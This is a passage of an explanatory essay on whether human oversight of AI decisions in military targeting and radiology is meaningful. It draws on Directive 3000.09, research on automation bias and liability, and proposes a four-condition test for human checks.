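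For the US military, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but not that a person approve every strike. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects, so it already divides authority by type of case.

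Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close that gap.

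In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest one published. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

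The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, meaning one that redesigns military work around AI, not the order in which people see its output. The Pentagon has also ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system. The military would also have to record how it selected targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. Congress was still negotiating the final bill when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

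### Can people do what the rules ask?

People can't reliably meet some of these requirements. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed many of the planted errors. Being able to override a system also doesn't enable someone to tell when she should. The FDA has a stronger case for treating time as a condition for independent review. But reading the software's reasons doesn't provide other evidence, and explanations have made no significant difference to joint decisions on average.

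Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and suppliers blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. Under his proposal, the public could then review that justification.

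The evidence supports his first claim in many settings, but not all. The clinicians who read spinal X-rays were an exception, correctly settling 86% of their disagreements with the AI. His claim that oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt is harder to test, because we rarely know what an agency would have done without the promise of a human check. His proposal makes sense even if only some oversight fails, because an agency can't tell whether its own oversight works without measuring it.

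At the September hearing, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn made a similar point about the military: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could notice a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that a small change in the input can greatly change a statistical AI system's output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. An officer's experience with earlier recommendations may therefore be a poor guide to new ones.

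Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment testified that if commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, the software works within that limit. The officer who approves a strike may therefore have less influence on how many civilians die than the people who set the limit months earlier. Feldstein's testimony was expert opinion and included no measurements of how well officers catch mistakes.

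The Pentagon may not be collecting those measurements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements didn't align with the guidelines. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

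### Who gets the blame?

The person responsible for a human check can take the blame when it fails, even if nobody has measured whether it works. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

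One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the display had misled them. Her cases show that operators can be blamed for a system's failures, but not how often this happens. Operators are sometimes careless, and an inquiry that blames one isn't necessarily protecting a company.

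#### What do mock jurors think?

Experiments with mock jurors show how AI can affect the blame a doctor receives. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. Some participants read a version without AI, while others read a version in which an AI had either found the problem or missed it too.

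Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had found what she missed. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% judged against her. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less severe, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. That is reasonable, because in the earlier mammogram example 99 of the program's 108 marks were false alarms, so a radiologist who dismissed one would usually have been right.

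A second experiment, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. Its 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, she read it before and after the warning and missed the bleed both times. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

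The radiologist who read the scan twice answered before seeing the AI's result but also put in more effort, so we can't tell which of these the participants rewarded. Either way, a hospital could adopt this procedure to reduce its legal risk even if answering first didn't clearly improve accuracy, as in the earlier trials. Real jurors also hear from experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, so the effect in court could be smaller or larger.

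#### How could liability push doctors towards agreement?

Suppose an AI flags a scan and the radiologist thinks the chance of a bleed is p. Let H be the harm to the patient if she wrongly dismisses the flag, and C the harm if she wrongly accepts it. If she cares only about the patient, she should accept the flag when

p > C / (C + H)

If dismissing a correct flag would also cost her L in lawsuits and damage to her reputation, she will accept it when

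p > C / (C + H + L)

With C at 1 and H at 19, the first threshold is 5%. If L is 30, the second is 2%. If 1,000 flags each have a 3% chance of being a bleed, dismissing them all would miss 30 bleeds, for a total harm of 570, while accepting them all would cause 970 false alarms, for a total harm of 970. A radiologist who fears being sued will still accept them, because 3% is above the second threshold.

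A false alarm about a brain bleed can be serious. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* explains that, in the case its participants read, doctors gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed. But many strokes are caused by clots, and if the radiologist wrongly agrees with the AI that there is a bleed, a patient who needs the drug may not get it in time. That patient could also sue, but the radiologist and the AI would be on record as having agreed, which makes her mistake look more reasonable.

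Liability could therefore make joint decisions worse, even as rarer disagreements made human oversight look better. Showing a court the AI's error rate would reduce this pressure, as would a record of the radiologist's first judgement and her reason for overriding the AI.

### A test for meaningful checking

Summers accepts that people can't keep their present form of oversight if targeting runs at machine speed. He concludes that governments should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it, by agreeing now which judgements stay human and by using AI to improve the checks. This is a good reply to the view that Green's findings leave only full automation or a ban. It also fits the evidence that how people and AI work together matters, since independent tie-breakers used correct AI answers much better than people who received advice. But as Green argues, a redesigned check needs the same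 proof as the old one.

The witnesses' testimony suggests three conditions for a meaningful check: information, time and authority. These aren't sufficient. The radiologists in the knee study could reject advice and had their own view of each scan, yet they settled only 49% of disagreements correctly. So there should be a fourth condition about results.

1. The person has information that didn't come from the recommendation, such as her own earlier judgement, a patient's file or a new satellite image.
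2. She has enough time to use it.
3. She can refuse or postpone the decision, and won't be punished for doing so with good reason.
4. Records show that her overrides do more good than harm.

If a decision is yes-or-no and both kinds of error are equally bad, the last condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right, which is the break-even rate in another form. If the errors are not equally bad, their severity also matters. For example, stopping one strike on a school could justify many unnecessary delays.

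An organization needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to tell staff whose overrides are right 60% of the time from staff whose overrides are right only half the time. If staff override 5% of recommendations, collecting that many overrides takes about 4,000 recommendations. The organization also has to check a random sample of the recommendations staff accepted, because a person who approves everything makes no bad overrides but may still accept bad advice. Where outcomes are slow or unknown, it can mix in old cases with known answers and some deliberately wrong recommendations. Airports similarly test their screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage.

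The table compares the rules with these conditions.

| Condition | EU AI Act | FDA guidance | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Not required, though overseers must be able to interpret the output | Professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation | Not required, though staff must be able to understand the system's data sources |
| Enough time | No minimum | Software for time-critical decisions may lose its exemption | No minimum |
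| Authority to refuse | Required | Assumed | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Measured override quality | Not required | Not required for the exemption | Realistic testing of the weapon, but no separate measure of overrides |

No accuracy score can show whether a patient should accept a risk or whether a lawful strike is wise. In those decisions, the fourth condition applies only to the factual part, such as whether a building is a base, and the person still needs the other three.

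When a check fails the test, what to do depends on how well anyone has measured the AI's performance. A clinic can let a thoroughly tested retinal program decide, while the clinic and the program's maker are responsible for its decisions. The officer with twenty minutes for twelve buildings has no such evidence about his list. If he can't send the drone and wait for its pictures, he should leave the building off the day's targets.
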